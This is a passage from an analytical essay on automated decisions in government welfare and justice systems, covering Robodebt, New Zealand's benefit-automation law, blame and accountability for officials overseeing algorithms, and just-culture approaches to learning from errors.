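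### A promised framework and a private bill

iTnews reports that the Australian government has asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended legislation in July 2023, and in September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney complained that the legislation still did not exist.

Kate Chaney MP's bill, introduced on 7 September, would set one standard for the whole federal government. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes three main duties: disclosing where agencies use automation, letting a person override high-risk decisions, and giving people a fast right to review. The argument for a common standard is that Australia has been fixing systems one at a time. Chaney objects that the government's change to aged care applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect", and that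 nothing similar protects people in other services.

She also reports that more than 80 percent of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them. People who answer a local MP's survey may not be typical, and discomfort is weak evidence of which decisions software makes badly. As an independent, she needs other members' votes for the bill to become law, whereas the NDIS provisions already have legal force.

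### New Zealand's new power

New Zealand gave its welfare ministry a similar power with much less debate. According to the Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement (2026), an automated decision is one made without substantial human involvement, and earlier law allowed only targeted uses. Parliament passed the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* under urgency on 29 May 2026, and it became law on 4 June (New Zealand Parliament, 2026).

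According to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026), the ministry can now approve a system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under specified provisions, with appropriate safeguards. The minister, Louise Upston, however, said in the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that software would make only straightforward decisions that needed no discretion, and that the law contained requirements on bias, transparency and human oversight. The ministry said its plans did not involve generative AI.

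Upston's assurance about what the ministry will automate and the Australian department's reference to routine claims may well be sincere, but both describe plans that a successor could change. A legislature that wants to permit only simple decisions can write that limit into the statute.

Work and Income, the Ministry of Social Development's benefits service, said staff could start automating more rules-based decisions from 1 July (*Modernising our processes*, 2026). In September the ministry amended nine welfare programmes to fit the new law (*Instrument amending Welfare Programmes*, 2026).

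CCS Disability Action, a disability organisation, complains in *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) that the public had no chance to make submissions. The country's Human Rights Commission had warned that skipping the select committee removed a chance to test the safeguards. CCS Disability Action also says that the government expects to pay $55 million less in benefits over four years, although according to Upston's announcement, eligibility has not changed.

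Both statements could be true. The ministry might save the money by correcting overpayments sooner, or by stopping benefits for eligible people who don't answer an automated request. The total doesn't show which, and a committee hearing would have been a good place to ask.

### How a weak safeguard can help a bad system

Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight do harm even when reviewers do their best. He argues that people have good reasons to doubt a government algorithm, such as its errors, its bias or its inability to consider unusual circumstances. Officials answer these doubts by promising that a human will check the results. If the human can't fix the problems, the promise removes the opposition but leaves the problems in place.

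One of his examples is the Austrian employment service, which used an algorithm to decide what help to offer job-seekers. The agency praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics raised concerns, it described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. The agency could claim both that the software was better than its staff and that staff would correct it.

Green argues that if policymakers wouldn't trust an algorithm without a large number of overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. Even a perfect reviewer would not solve the whole problem, because some people object to a system's purpose. Correcting errors in a surveillance program, for example, makes it more accurate but doesn't address objections to the surveillance itself.

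Some evidence suggests that the promise of human oversight has the effect he fears. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its recommendation, even though their adjustments made the results less accurate. The pattern he describes also fits Upston's assurance about human oversight.

But governments don't always need this cover. Australia introduced its aged care algorithm without letting assessors override the funding level, and the complaints that followed were mainly about the lack of a human decision-maker. The argument also depends on how badly reviewers perform. Green wrote that the vast majority of research showed people could not oversee algorithms reliably, but the studies of bail judges and hotline screeners had mixed results. An agency therefore can't assume that human oversight will either work or fail.

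### Written justification, then public approval

Green's alternative would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions before adopting it. In the first of two stages, the agency would write a report explaining why using the algorithm is appropriate and how it knows that any human oversight will work. Some uses would be forbidden regardless of the report. For the others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, as this table summarises.

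| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is less trustworthy** | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **Algorithm is more trustworthy** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

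A trustworthy algorithm, in his sense, is one that has passed rigorous and open tests for the task. Higher stakes require stronger tests. Public confidence doesn't make an algorithm trustworthy, because people often trust bad algorithms and distrust good ones.

The table gives sensible results for the earlier cases. Adding up a claimant's verified fortnightly earnings needs little discretion, so reliable software can do it alone. Robodebt's calculation also needed little discretion, but its use of annual averages made it untrustworthy, so people should have made the decisions. MiDAS belongs in the cell where the algorithm has no role, because its data was unreliable and judging whether someone intended to deceive needs a great deal of discretion.

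Before an agency has people and software work together, it has to test the combination. Green suggests testing first with members of the public in an online experiment, which is quick and harms nobody, and then with the officials who would use the system. The agency could also test improvements, such as making officials record their own view before they see the algorithm's output. It should adopt the algorithm only if the results suggest that decisions will improve. It should then keep monitoring, for example by comparing overrides across racial groups.

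In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body can refuse approval. One model is a 2018 surveillance technology ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department that wants such technology must report on its uses and effects, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could use the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, accepts comments and explains how the final version deals with them. Courts can overturn a regulation if the agency ignored serious comments.

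No policy in Green's survey required agencies to test people and software together before deployment, or to win public approval. The New Zealand and NDIS laws don't meet his standard either. Elected members voted for both, but they approved a general power to automate before anyone could examine the particular systems that would use it.

### Delay, self-serving reports and the missing baseline

Approval takes time, and people can suffer while they wait for a better system. If new software would prevent 200 wrongful refusals a month, a six-month approval process would leave 1,200 people without money they should have received. Green answers this objection only briefly. He would require the process only when the stakes are high enough, and he intends his online experiments to be fast. He also points out that an agency can still improve its service in other ways without the algorithm.

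The delay seems worth accepting for systems that take money away or refuse essential help. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and the Australian government was still paying for it a decade after it began. The objection to delay is stronger for software that only grants benefits to people who clearly qualify, because its mistakes rarely leave anyone destitute. A lighter process would be enough for such software if it refuses nobody and passes every doubtful case to an official.

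Letting an agency report on its own project is also risky, because the agency can choose easy test cases, leave out the groups the system serves worst, or measure accuracy in a flattering way. Green relies on publication and a vote to prevent this. He would also open the source code, training data and development process to scrutiny, which would let outsiders repeat some of the tests.

Publication would probably have helped with Robodebt. The government's lawyers had advised that averaging did not fit the legislation, and the department would have had to explain in a public report why it disagreed. A vote is less reliable protection. People on benefits are an often unpopular minority, and public anger about fraud helped produce the harsh Dutch childcare regime. The approving body should therefore have its own experts, or at least money to hire some, and courts should still be able to stop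 a system that voters like.

The objection about baselines is the most difficult. Agencies seldom know how often their officials are wrong, so a new algorithm with a measured error rate of 8 percent may look worse than a human process whose unmeasured rate is 15 percent. Green would leave decisions to humans unless research shows that an algorithm improves them. An agency that wants to automate must then measure its current performance, but one that keeps its existing process need not. Under this rule, the old Dutch grants office, which made smaller payments to girls who could sew, would not have had to justify its process.

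He replies in part that existing rules already constrain officials' discretion. They do, but one could say the same of rules on software, and he doesn't accept those without evidence. A fairer test would have officials and the algorithm decide the same random sample of past cases, with independent experts establishing the right answers. If the officials did badly, the agency would have to fix its human process even if it rejected the algorithm.

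### What assessments, registers and cancellations show

Public registers are the easiest form of disclosure, but agencies often leave them incomplete. Britain has a standard form for describing government algorithms, and central departments have been required to use it since 2024. By January 2025, departments and other bodies had published only 33 records, according to the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee.

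Australian agencies did little better without a dedicated register. The federal information regulator examined 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions, iTnews reports. Four disclosed that they did so, but even they were unclear about how they used automated decisions. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. Some of the 23 may not have used their power to automate, but a claimant can't tell which. None had published a policy on how they use the technology.

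A register also depends on officials recognising that their software belongs in it. An official who thinks "algorithm" means machine learning may never list a spreadsheet that calculates debts. An entry that describes a program as a tool to support staff won't show that staff accept everything it produces.

Amsterdam carried out a serious assessment of Smart Check, an algorithm meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported that the city hired outside experts, tested for bias and consulted a council that represents welfare clients. The council opposed the idea. Early tests found that the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. After the developers adjusted the training data, the difference largely disappeared in the tests.

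The city then piloted the model on real applications. The model was now biased in a different direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project. Testing on old data would not have been enough, because the model looked acceptable until the city used it on new applicants. The pilot mattered because the city compared the model with its caseworkers and was willing to accept disappointing results.

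Other governments have stopped systems much later. In their 2022 report *Automating Public Services*, Joanna Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab traced 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. Agencies often stopped a system because they doubted that it worked, or because of lawsuits or public criticism. The researchers could count only publicly known systems, so their total would miss bad proposals that agencies rejected in planning meetings.

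A cancelled Dutch system shows the risk of relying too heavily on elected bodies. The government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to combine data from several agencies and identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. Parliament had passed the legislation for SyRI, but in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that it violated the right to private life, partly because the government had revealed too little about how the system worked for anyone to check it.

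## What does blame do to officials' decisions?

A law that requires an official to approve each automated decision also makes her the obvious person to blame when a decision is wrong. She then has reason to avoid whichever mistake would get her into more trouble, accepting a wrong result or overriding a right one. Lawmakers may hope that the risk of blame will make her careful to avoid both.

### How uneven blame discourages overrides

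A small model shows how this works. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers in a real office. Suppose software recommends refusing a claim, and an official who has read the file thinks there is a probability *p* that the refusal is wrong. Let *F* be the blame she would get for following a wrong recommendation, and *V* the blame she would get for overriding a right one. Her expected blame is *pF* if she follows the software and (1 − *p*)*V* if she overrides it. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she overrides when

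*pF* ≥ (1 − *p*)*V*

Adding *pV* to both sides and dividing by *V* + *F* gives

*p* ≥ *V* / (*V* + *F*)

If wrongly overriding the software and wrongly accepting its decision bring equal blame, an official trying to minimize blame overrides whenever she thinks the software is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame as a wrong acceptance, she overrides only when she is at least 80 percent sure the software is wrong.

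Suppose an official who wants to minimize blame has 100 refusals on her desk and correctly judges that each has a 70 percent chance of being wrong. If she is blamed equally for wrongful refusals and wrongful grants, she overrides them all, which corrects 70 wrongful refusals and creates 30 wrongful grants. If she is blamed four times as much for a wrongful grant, she overrides none, and 70 people go without money they should have received.

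This ratio can arise because wrong overrides are more likely to come to light, even if her employer punishes them no more severely than wrongful refusals. Suppose managers check 28 percent of overrides, while only 7 percent of wrongful refusals lead to a successful appeal. If she would get the same reprimand for either error, her expected blame for a wrong override is four times as high.

Doubling all the penalties would not change how sure an official must be before she overrides the software, because that threshold depends only on the ratio between the penalties. But it would give her a stronger reason to open the file and find out whether the software is right. Blame can therefore make officials more careful without discouraging overrides, but only if the agency gets the ratio right. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful grant, she ought to override a refusal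 once she is 25 percent sure that it is wrong, so a threshold of 80 percent is far too high.

Real officials also care about claimants, their own professional standards and getting home on time, so few will behave exactly as the model predicts.

### Protection from blame in Kentucky

The best field evidence comes from Kentucky's bail courts, where the legislature began recommending against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants in June 2011. Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. She excluded offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because including them would have meant that the mix of defendants changed at the same time as the recommendation.

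After the law took effect, defendants with 13 points, who received the recommendation, got lenient bail (release without having to post money) 12.7 percentage points more often than defendants with 14. Judges also heard that defendants with 13 points were "moderate risk" and those with 14 were "high risk," and the group with 14 was more likely to have a felony conviction. Both of these differences existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves about 6.2 percentage points, an increase of roughly 40 percent over the 16 percent rate among defendants with 14 points.

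The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that they had already been using it in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other cases lowers the effect of the recommendation to as little as 4.6 points, or about 30 percent. People still quote the 50 percent figure from Albright's March 2024 version, but the latest version, from April 2025, gives 30 to 40 percent. The estimate is also not very precise, because it relies on less than three months of cases from before the law.

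Albright reads the result as protection from blame because judges could already learn the defendant's risk level, so the recommendation gave them no new information. If recommendations worked only by improving predictions, this one should have changed nothing. She also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a score that these people were low risk, yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

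Her explanation starts from the fact that a judge's mistakes are visible only when the judge releases someone. Suppose a judge loses 10 units of reputation when someone she releases misses court or is arrested again, and 2 on average when she requires money bail. She will release people whose chance of either outcome is below 20 percent. If half the blame for a bad release falls on the legislature's recommendation, she loses 5 units instead of 10, and will release people whose chance is below 40 percent.

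The data fit this account, but Albright did not measure what judges feared. Some may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Either motive would also have led to more lenient bail without any change in blame.

Most judges also remained far from full compliance with the recommendation. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants whom Kentucky released before trial rose only from 63 to 67 percent. Following every recommendation would have added 37 points. Releases may have risen less than lenient bail decisions did because some defendants who no longer had to post money would have paid it and been released anyway.

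The protection made Kentucky's judges more lenient, but fear of blame can also lead to harsher decisions, depending on which decision the software's recommendation covers. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports the opposite effect among American judges facing re-election. Just before the vote, they were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and there was little change in how many defendants missed court or reoffended. The extra scrutiny seems to have put more people in jail without making the public noticeably safer.

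When an agency adds a recommendation to a score, it is choosing which of its officials' decisions to protect from blame. If a benefits program flags only suspicious claims, an official can cite the flag to defend a refusal but has no similar defense for a payment. If the program also recommended immediate payment for claims that clearly qualified, the official could cite that recommendation if a payment turned out to be a mistake.

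### Whom does the public blame?

Kentucky's judges may have expected voters to blame the legislature for some of the judges' mistakes, but voters might not have done so. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy gave 2,765 Americans a story about a judge who puts a repeat drunk driver on probation. The driver then kills a pedestrian. The judge decides alone in some versions, and in others she follows or rejects advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

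Participants blamed the judge about 9 percent more when she had agreed with the algorithm's advice than when she had decided alone, and about 6 percent more when she had rejected a recommendation of prison. They also put some blame on the algorithm, but this did not reduce the judge's share. The effects were small, made no difference to whether people would vote for her, and did not appear in a second study with a new sample.

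Differences among participants in that second study may help explain why the averages barely moved. People who trusted experts tended to blame the judge more for rejecting the algorithm's advice, while people who distrusted experts tended to blame her less. Some participants also blamed the judge more for agreeing with the algorithm, because they thought she had given up her duty to judge for herself.

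Judges in Kentucky could still be right to feel protected. The recommendation there came from elected legislators, whereas the algorithm in the survey came from computer scientists and criminal justice experts, and a judge may find it easier to defend following the law than following a program. The managers, journalists and election opponents who can end an official's career are also rarely a representative sample of the public, and they can quote a rejected risk score against the official. Albright mentions that after a man released on low bail killed people, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with a risk assessment. Officials also act on the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame they would get.

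Agencies don't escape blame by automating. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination by a public organisation. Participants held the organisation no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. But they held it more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside company had. An agency that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to buy its software, even though it may then understand the software less well and find it harder to correct.

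### The moral crumple zone

After an accident in an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what went wrong. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the pattern a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash so that the passengers don't take the full force.

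One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, not that the valve had closed. The operators misunderstood the problem and made it worse. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, but the operators had been working with a misleading panel and poor training for such an event.

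A benefits office can create the same arrangement without intending to. Suppose a caseworker has seven minutes to check a file that needs 12, and her screen shows a refusal but not the payslip behind it. She clicks "approve" on the refusal. If it turns out to be wrong, an investigator who asks only who made the decision will find her, because the agency's records contain her name and the time of the click but not the names of the manager who set the target or the designer who left the payslip off the screen.

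Elish developed the idea from a few accidents, which don't show how common the danger is. The survey results are at least consistent with the idea. If the public blames a judge just as much when an algorithm advised her badly, a caseworker who approves the software's mistakes can't expect to be blamed less for them.

An operator may feel less responsible than other people consider her to be. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos from a self-flying delivery drone and choose one of six actions in each emergency. For some participants, an AI system blocked the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. All participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. The researchers designed the last emergency so that the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

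Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, and felt that they had contributed less to it and understood it less well. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The participants were not trained overseers and their choices had no real consequences, but an Australian aged care assessor who cannot change a funding level is in a similar position to the people with one option, and may well stop seeing the result as something for her to question.

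The accuracy results are a reason not to judge oversight by how responsible the overseer feels, because an official can feel fully responsible for her decisions and still make them badly. People with one option chose correctly most often, because the AI had removed all the wrong ones. People with two options were no more accurate than people with six.

### Answering for the result or for the method

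An agency can hold an official accountable for whether her decision turned out to be right (outcome accountability) or for how she reached it (process accountability). If she is accountable for outcomes, she has to answer for a refusal that a tribunal later overturns. Process accountability requires her to show that she opened the payslip, compared it with the wage on the screen and gave a sensible reason, whatever the tribunal decides.

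Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in an experiment published in 2000. Students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. Students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance overlooked fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Holding people accountable for accuracy can therefore make them check the machine, but a caseworker whose manager asks only about her speed has no such reason to check.

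The effect is weaker in some other settings. In an earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, imposing accountability on professional pilots made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors, but the researchers couldn't create that feeling through instructions.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in hiring. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some first read that they were responsible for the decision, some read that the system could make errors, and the rest got general information. The warning about errors made people check the applicants' details more thoroughly, but the reminder of responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. An agency may therefore benefit less from having officials sign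 a statement accepting responsibility than from giving them a page describing how the software goes wrong.

Reading a reminder is a mild form of accountability, since nobody in the experiment had to defend a choice afterwards. In a 1999 review of the psychology, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People have to learn that they will be held accountable before they make up their minds. Their audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and about how the decision was reached, and hold views that the decision-makers can't guess. People who already know what the audience wants to hear tend to give that answer, while those who have already decided look for arguments to defend their choice.

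An official who knows that her manager dislikes overrides can easily guess which decision he would prefer. Lerner and Tetlock's account implies that making her justify each override to him would encourage her to agree with the software rather than to exercise better judgement.

In the blame model, process accountability has the advantage of making the blame for the two mistakes more equal, which moves the threshold from 80 percent towards 50. A reviewer who looks at the method can check a sample of accepted recommendations as well as overrides, and can criticise an official for approving a refusal without opening the payslip, even if nobody appealed. Outcome accountability depends on errors being discovered, so it favours whichever mistake people are less likely to notice.

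Later experiments have produced more mixed evidence for process accountability. In 2011, Bart de Langhe and colleagues found that it improved judgements in simple tasks, where people could consider each fact separately, but not in complex ones, where the meaning of one fact depended on others. Checking income against a payslip resembles the simple tasks, while deciding how much home help a woman with dementia and a frail husband needs is closer to the complex ones.

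In 2017, Welton Chang and colleagues reported on a ten-month tournament in which they randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and their lead grew over time. Process accountability led people to share more useful knowledge, and combining the two kinds produced some of each benefit.

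Forecasters can learn from outcomes because they find out whether each prediction came true, but officials who handle benefits seldom find out whether their decisions were right. Until an agency can tell them which decisions were wrong, including refusals that nobody appealed, it has little fair basis for judging them by outcomes. It could get this information by auditing a random sample of decisions. The audit would have to check whether each decision was right, because an audit of method alone can reward officials for writing tidy reasons for bad decisions.

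### The case for sanctions

The people who ordered a badly designed screen or hid its faults should not be spared blame just because it is dangerous to blame the caseworker who used it. There are good reasons to punish officials after a failure like Robodebt, and a policy of learning from errors does not serve all the purposes of punishment.

Deterrence is the most practical reason to blame officials. A minister or senior official who promises large savings gets credit at once, while claimants suffer if the scheme is unlawful. Scott Morrison, who initiated Robodebt as social services minister, became Treasurer in 2015, the year it began. The Independent Australia opinion piece *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* links his promotion to the A$1 billion the scheme was supposed to save. An ambitious person might reasonably take the risk if the worst consequence of failure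 is an awkward inquiry years later, but a real chance of losing their career would make it less attractive.

Deterrence should also work better on senior officials than on caseworkers, because senior officials have weeks to decide, lawyers to consult and the authority to stop a program. In Robodebt, lawyers had warned of the problem before the first debt went out, so a better-designed form wasn't needed to discover it. Officials needed to take the legal advice seriously, and fear of punishment is a fairly good reason to do so.

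Sanctions for deception also protect the other checks, because an ombudsman, a court or a cabinet can only judge a system on what officials tell them. If officials can mislead them without penalty, every investigation becomes easier to defeat. Even policies that protect people who make honest mistakes, such as the just culture that some industries practise, allow punishment for concealing the truth.

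Justice for victims also matters, whether or not it improves anyone's behaviour. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, told reporters the government had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017. The government demanded money from people like her based on guesses and expected them to prove their innocence. They can fairly object when the officials responsible face a much gentler process.

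### What happened to the people behind Robodebt

The Royal Commission's July 2023 report had a sealed section that referred individuals to other bodies for possible action. Disciplinary cases went to the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of federal employees. By June 2024 it had found that four current and three former public servants had breached their obligations. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reported that their agencies could choose sanctions ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion. The final count that September was 97 breaches by 12 people, two of whom had run departments. Those who had already left the public service were protected from fines and demotion.

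Six people were also referred to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate them. It argued that the Royal Commission had already explored their conduct. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that it also argued it had no power to impose a sanction or compensate anyone. It began an investigation in April 2025, after an inquiry into how it had handled the referrals.

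In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). According to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing a cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation.

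Both findings are about deceiving someone whose job was to check. The Ombudsman has faced heavy criticism for failing to stop Robodebt, but it may have failed partly because a senior official had misled it.

The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not make an obvious inquiry. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the later investigation attributed his failure to realise that the advice he received was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison welcomed the result as a rejection of the Royal Commission's key findings about him. The two inquiries disagreed about the most senior person involved partly because the second had to decide the narrower question of corruption, and conduct can be careless or even improper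 without meeting the legal definition of corruption.

The commission did not refer anyone for criminal charges, which de Somerville called "grossly disappointing". It also made no recommendations. It had held its hearings in private, partly to avoid prejudicing any later prosecution, but no one had been prosecuted as of July 2026, according to On Line Opinion's *Australia's anti-corruption commissions have gone too far*. Victims therefore saw neither a trial nor the questioning of witnesses, though they could read the 445-page report.

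It is hard to tell whether any of this has changed how officials behave. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) quotes a critic who says senior public servants still stonewall parliamentary committees and mishandle requests for information. That is one person's opinion, and he does not compare their conduct with earlier years.

Australia's aged care assessment tool is a more concrete test, though one case can't settle the question. The health department introduced it in November 2025, more than a year after the disciplinary findings, and the Ombudsman concluded that the department did not properly understand the law behind it. Nobody has shown that officials there lied, as two officials did over Robodebt. Fear of punishment may have made them more honest without making them more competent. Or the sanctions may have come too late to frighten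 anyone, since the finding against Withnell came 11 years after the conduct it concerned. Research on crime generally finds that a high chance of being caught deters people more than a severe penalty does.

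## Can an agency learn from errors without excusing them?

Fear of punishment may stop an official from lying, but it doesn't help one who has misunderstood the law or whose screen leaves out a payslip. After decades of studying such mistakes in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, many researchers concluded that punishing the last person to touch the controls does little to prevent the next accident. They also had to decide how to treat people who behave recklessly or hide the truth.

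### From the last mistake to the conditions behind it

The British psychologist James Reason divided the causes of accidents into active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is a mistake by someone doing the work, such as a pilot or a nurse. A latent condition comes from an earlier decision by a designer, manager or legislator, and may do no visible harm for years. In Michigan, an investigator who confirmed a false fraud finding committed an active failure. The latent condition was the agency's use of averaged wages, which could have misled anyone in the same job.

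Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident occurring when the holes line up. Robodebt's software divided people's incomes exactly as its designers intended, whereas Reason's picture suggests that something has to malfunction.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory that treats an accident as a failure of control, in which nobody enforced a limit that would have kept people safe. For Robodebt, the limit might have been "no debt without evidence of what the person earned in each fortnight". *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) reports that Leveson traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous 20 years to flawed requirements, not coding errors.

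Dobbe applies her work to AI, explaining that whoever or whatever controls a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, the power to affect the process, feedback about its state, and an accurate model of how it works. An Australian aged care assessor who can't change a funding level lacks the power to affect the process. Robodebt lacked feedback about fortnightly earnings.

Dobbe also explains why investigators so often blame the operator. Staff adapt written procedures because they are short of time or know something the designers didn't, so after an accident an investigator can nearly always find a rule that somebody broke.

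He says AI played a central role in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but his four conditions point just as directly to the repayment rule, which set no limit on how much a family could lose.

Eileen Munro, a professor of social policy, brought this way of thinking to child protection. In 2010 the British government asked her to review services in England, less than three years after the death of Peter Connelly ("Baby P"), a toddler in a family that social workers had been visiting. Sharon Shoesmith, the local director of children's services, had lost her job over the case, and the Court of Appeal later ruled her dismissal unfair. In *When things go wrong in care*, the lawyer James Arrowsmith notes that the number of children taken into care rose significantly around that time, and asks whether all those removals were necessary. The timing alone can't show that fear of blame caused the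 rise.

Munro's final report, in 2011, described how inquiries into children's deaths had repeatedly found that staff broke procedures, and governments had responded by adding more. Social workers then spent more time on forms and deadlines and less with families. She recommended removing the national deadlines for assessments and having reviewers of deaths ask why people's actions had made sense to them. It's hard to tell whether her review made children safer, because much else changed in the same years, including council budgets.

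### Where a just culture draws the line

A just culture protects people who report honest mistakes and still punishes recklessness and concealment. James Reason recommended a substitution test to identify honest mistakes. Would a colleague with the same training, information and workload probably have done the same thing? If so, punishing this person achieves little, because the next one will make the same mistake.

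David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, added a category for shortcuts that people no longer see as risky, between honest slips and recklessness. He would support someone after a slip, coach someone who takes such a shortcut, and discipline someone who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk.

Suppose an official approves a refusal four seconds after opening it, without reading the medical report. If 18 of her 20 colleagues do the same on busy days, the agency should look first at its targets. If she alone does it, on quiet days and after two warnings, discipline is reasonable. If she later adds a note claiming she read the report, the agency should discipline her for lying, even if its targets explain her haste.

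Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, objects that the facts alone don't settle which errors are excusable and which are culpable. Someone with authority draws that line, so it matters a great deal who that person is. In Dobbe's summary, Dekker advises organisations to keep their handling of errors separate from performance reviews, explain how they reach judgements and allow appeals. He also advises them to involve people who know the daily work and give staff a say in choosing them. In a benefits office, the panel judging errors might include an experienced caseworker but not the manager who set the target.

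Mersey Care, an NHS trust in northwest England, looks like a promising example. In 2016 it adopted a version of just culture that focuses on repairing harm. A 2019 study reported fewer suspensions and dismissals, more incident reports, and an estimated benefit of about £2.5 million. But the study covered a single trust without a comparison group, and Dekker co-wrote it.

### One wrongful suspension, step by step

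Suppose a council pays Maria, who works part-time in a nursery, £520 a month towards her rent. In March the council's software records her February wages as £1,760, above the £1,200 limit, and an official approves suspending her payments. Maria had earned £880, but her employer had filed her pay a second time to correct a misspelling of her name, and the software added the two amounts. The council takes seven weeks to restore the payments, and by then she is behind with her rent.

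An investigation aimed at assigning blame could finish in an afternoon, because the log contains the name of the official who approved the suspension. An investigator who follows Leveson starts with the loss and the limit that should have prevented it. Here the limit might be that the council must not stop a payment until someone has confirmed the wages. The investigator then examines every person and program that could have enforced that limit.

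| | Meant to control | Information available | Why the action made sense | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tax authority's data feed** | Accuracy of wage records | Both filings, with no sign that one was a correction | Designers built it for annual tax, and staff corrected totals later | Mark corrections |
| **Council's software** | Which payments it recommends stopping | Two amounts for February | Some claimants have two jobs, so designers had it add all wages | Query equal amounts from one employer |
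| **Official** | Whether a suspension goes ahead | The £1,760 total, but not the filings behind it | The last 40 totals she checked were right, and she had five minutes | Show the filings and allow time for a call |
| **Call-centre worker** | How fast urgent mistakes reach someone who can fix them | Maria's account of her payslip | His script told him to request a copy, and he couldn't restart payments | Let him restore payment while someone checks |
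| **Team manager** | Recurring errors | Number of cases closed, but not payments restored | She was meeting every target | Report restored payments by cause |
| **Director** | When the council may stop payments | Expected savings, but no estimate of wrongful suspensions | Auditors had criticised the council for stopping payments too slowly | Require contact with claimants before suspension |

The fourth column is the hardest to fill in honestly, because everyone now knows that the total was wrong. The investigator can ask the official to talk through her decision using a copy of the original screen. He can also show the same copy to ten of her colleagues who haven't heard about the case. If nine of them approve the suspension, she passes the substitution test.

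Some changes in the last column would prevent more wrongful suspensions than others. Suppose double filings cause 60 a month, spread across 40 officials. Retraining this official would prevent one or two at most. Showing officials the filings would prevent 30 if they then noticed half of the mistakes, and changing how the software adds wages would prevent all 60.

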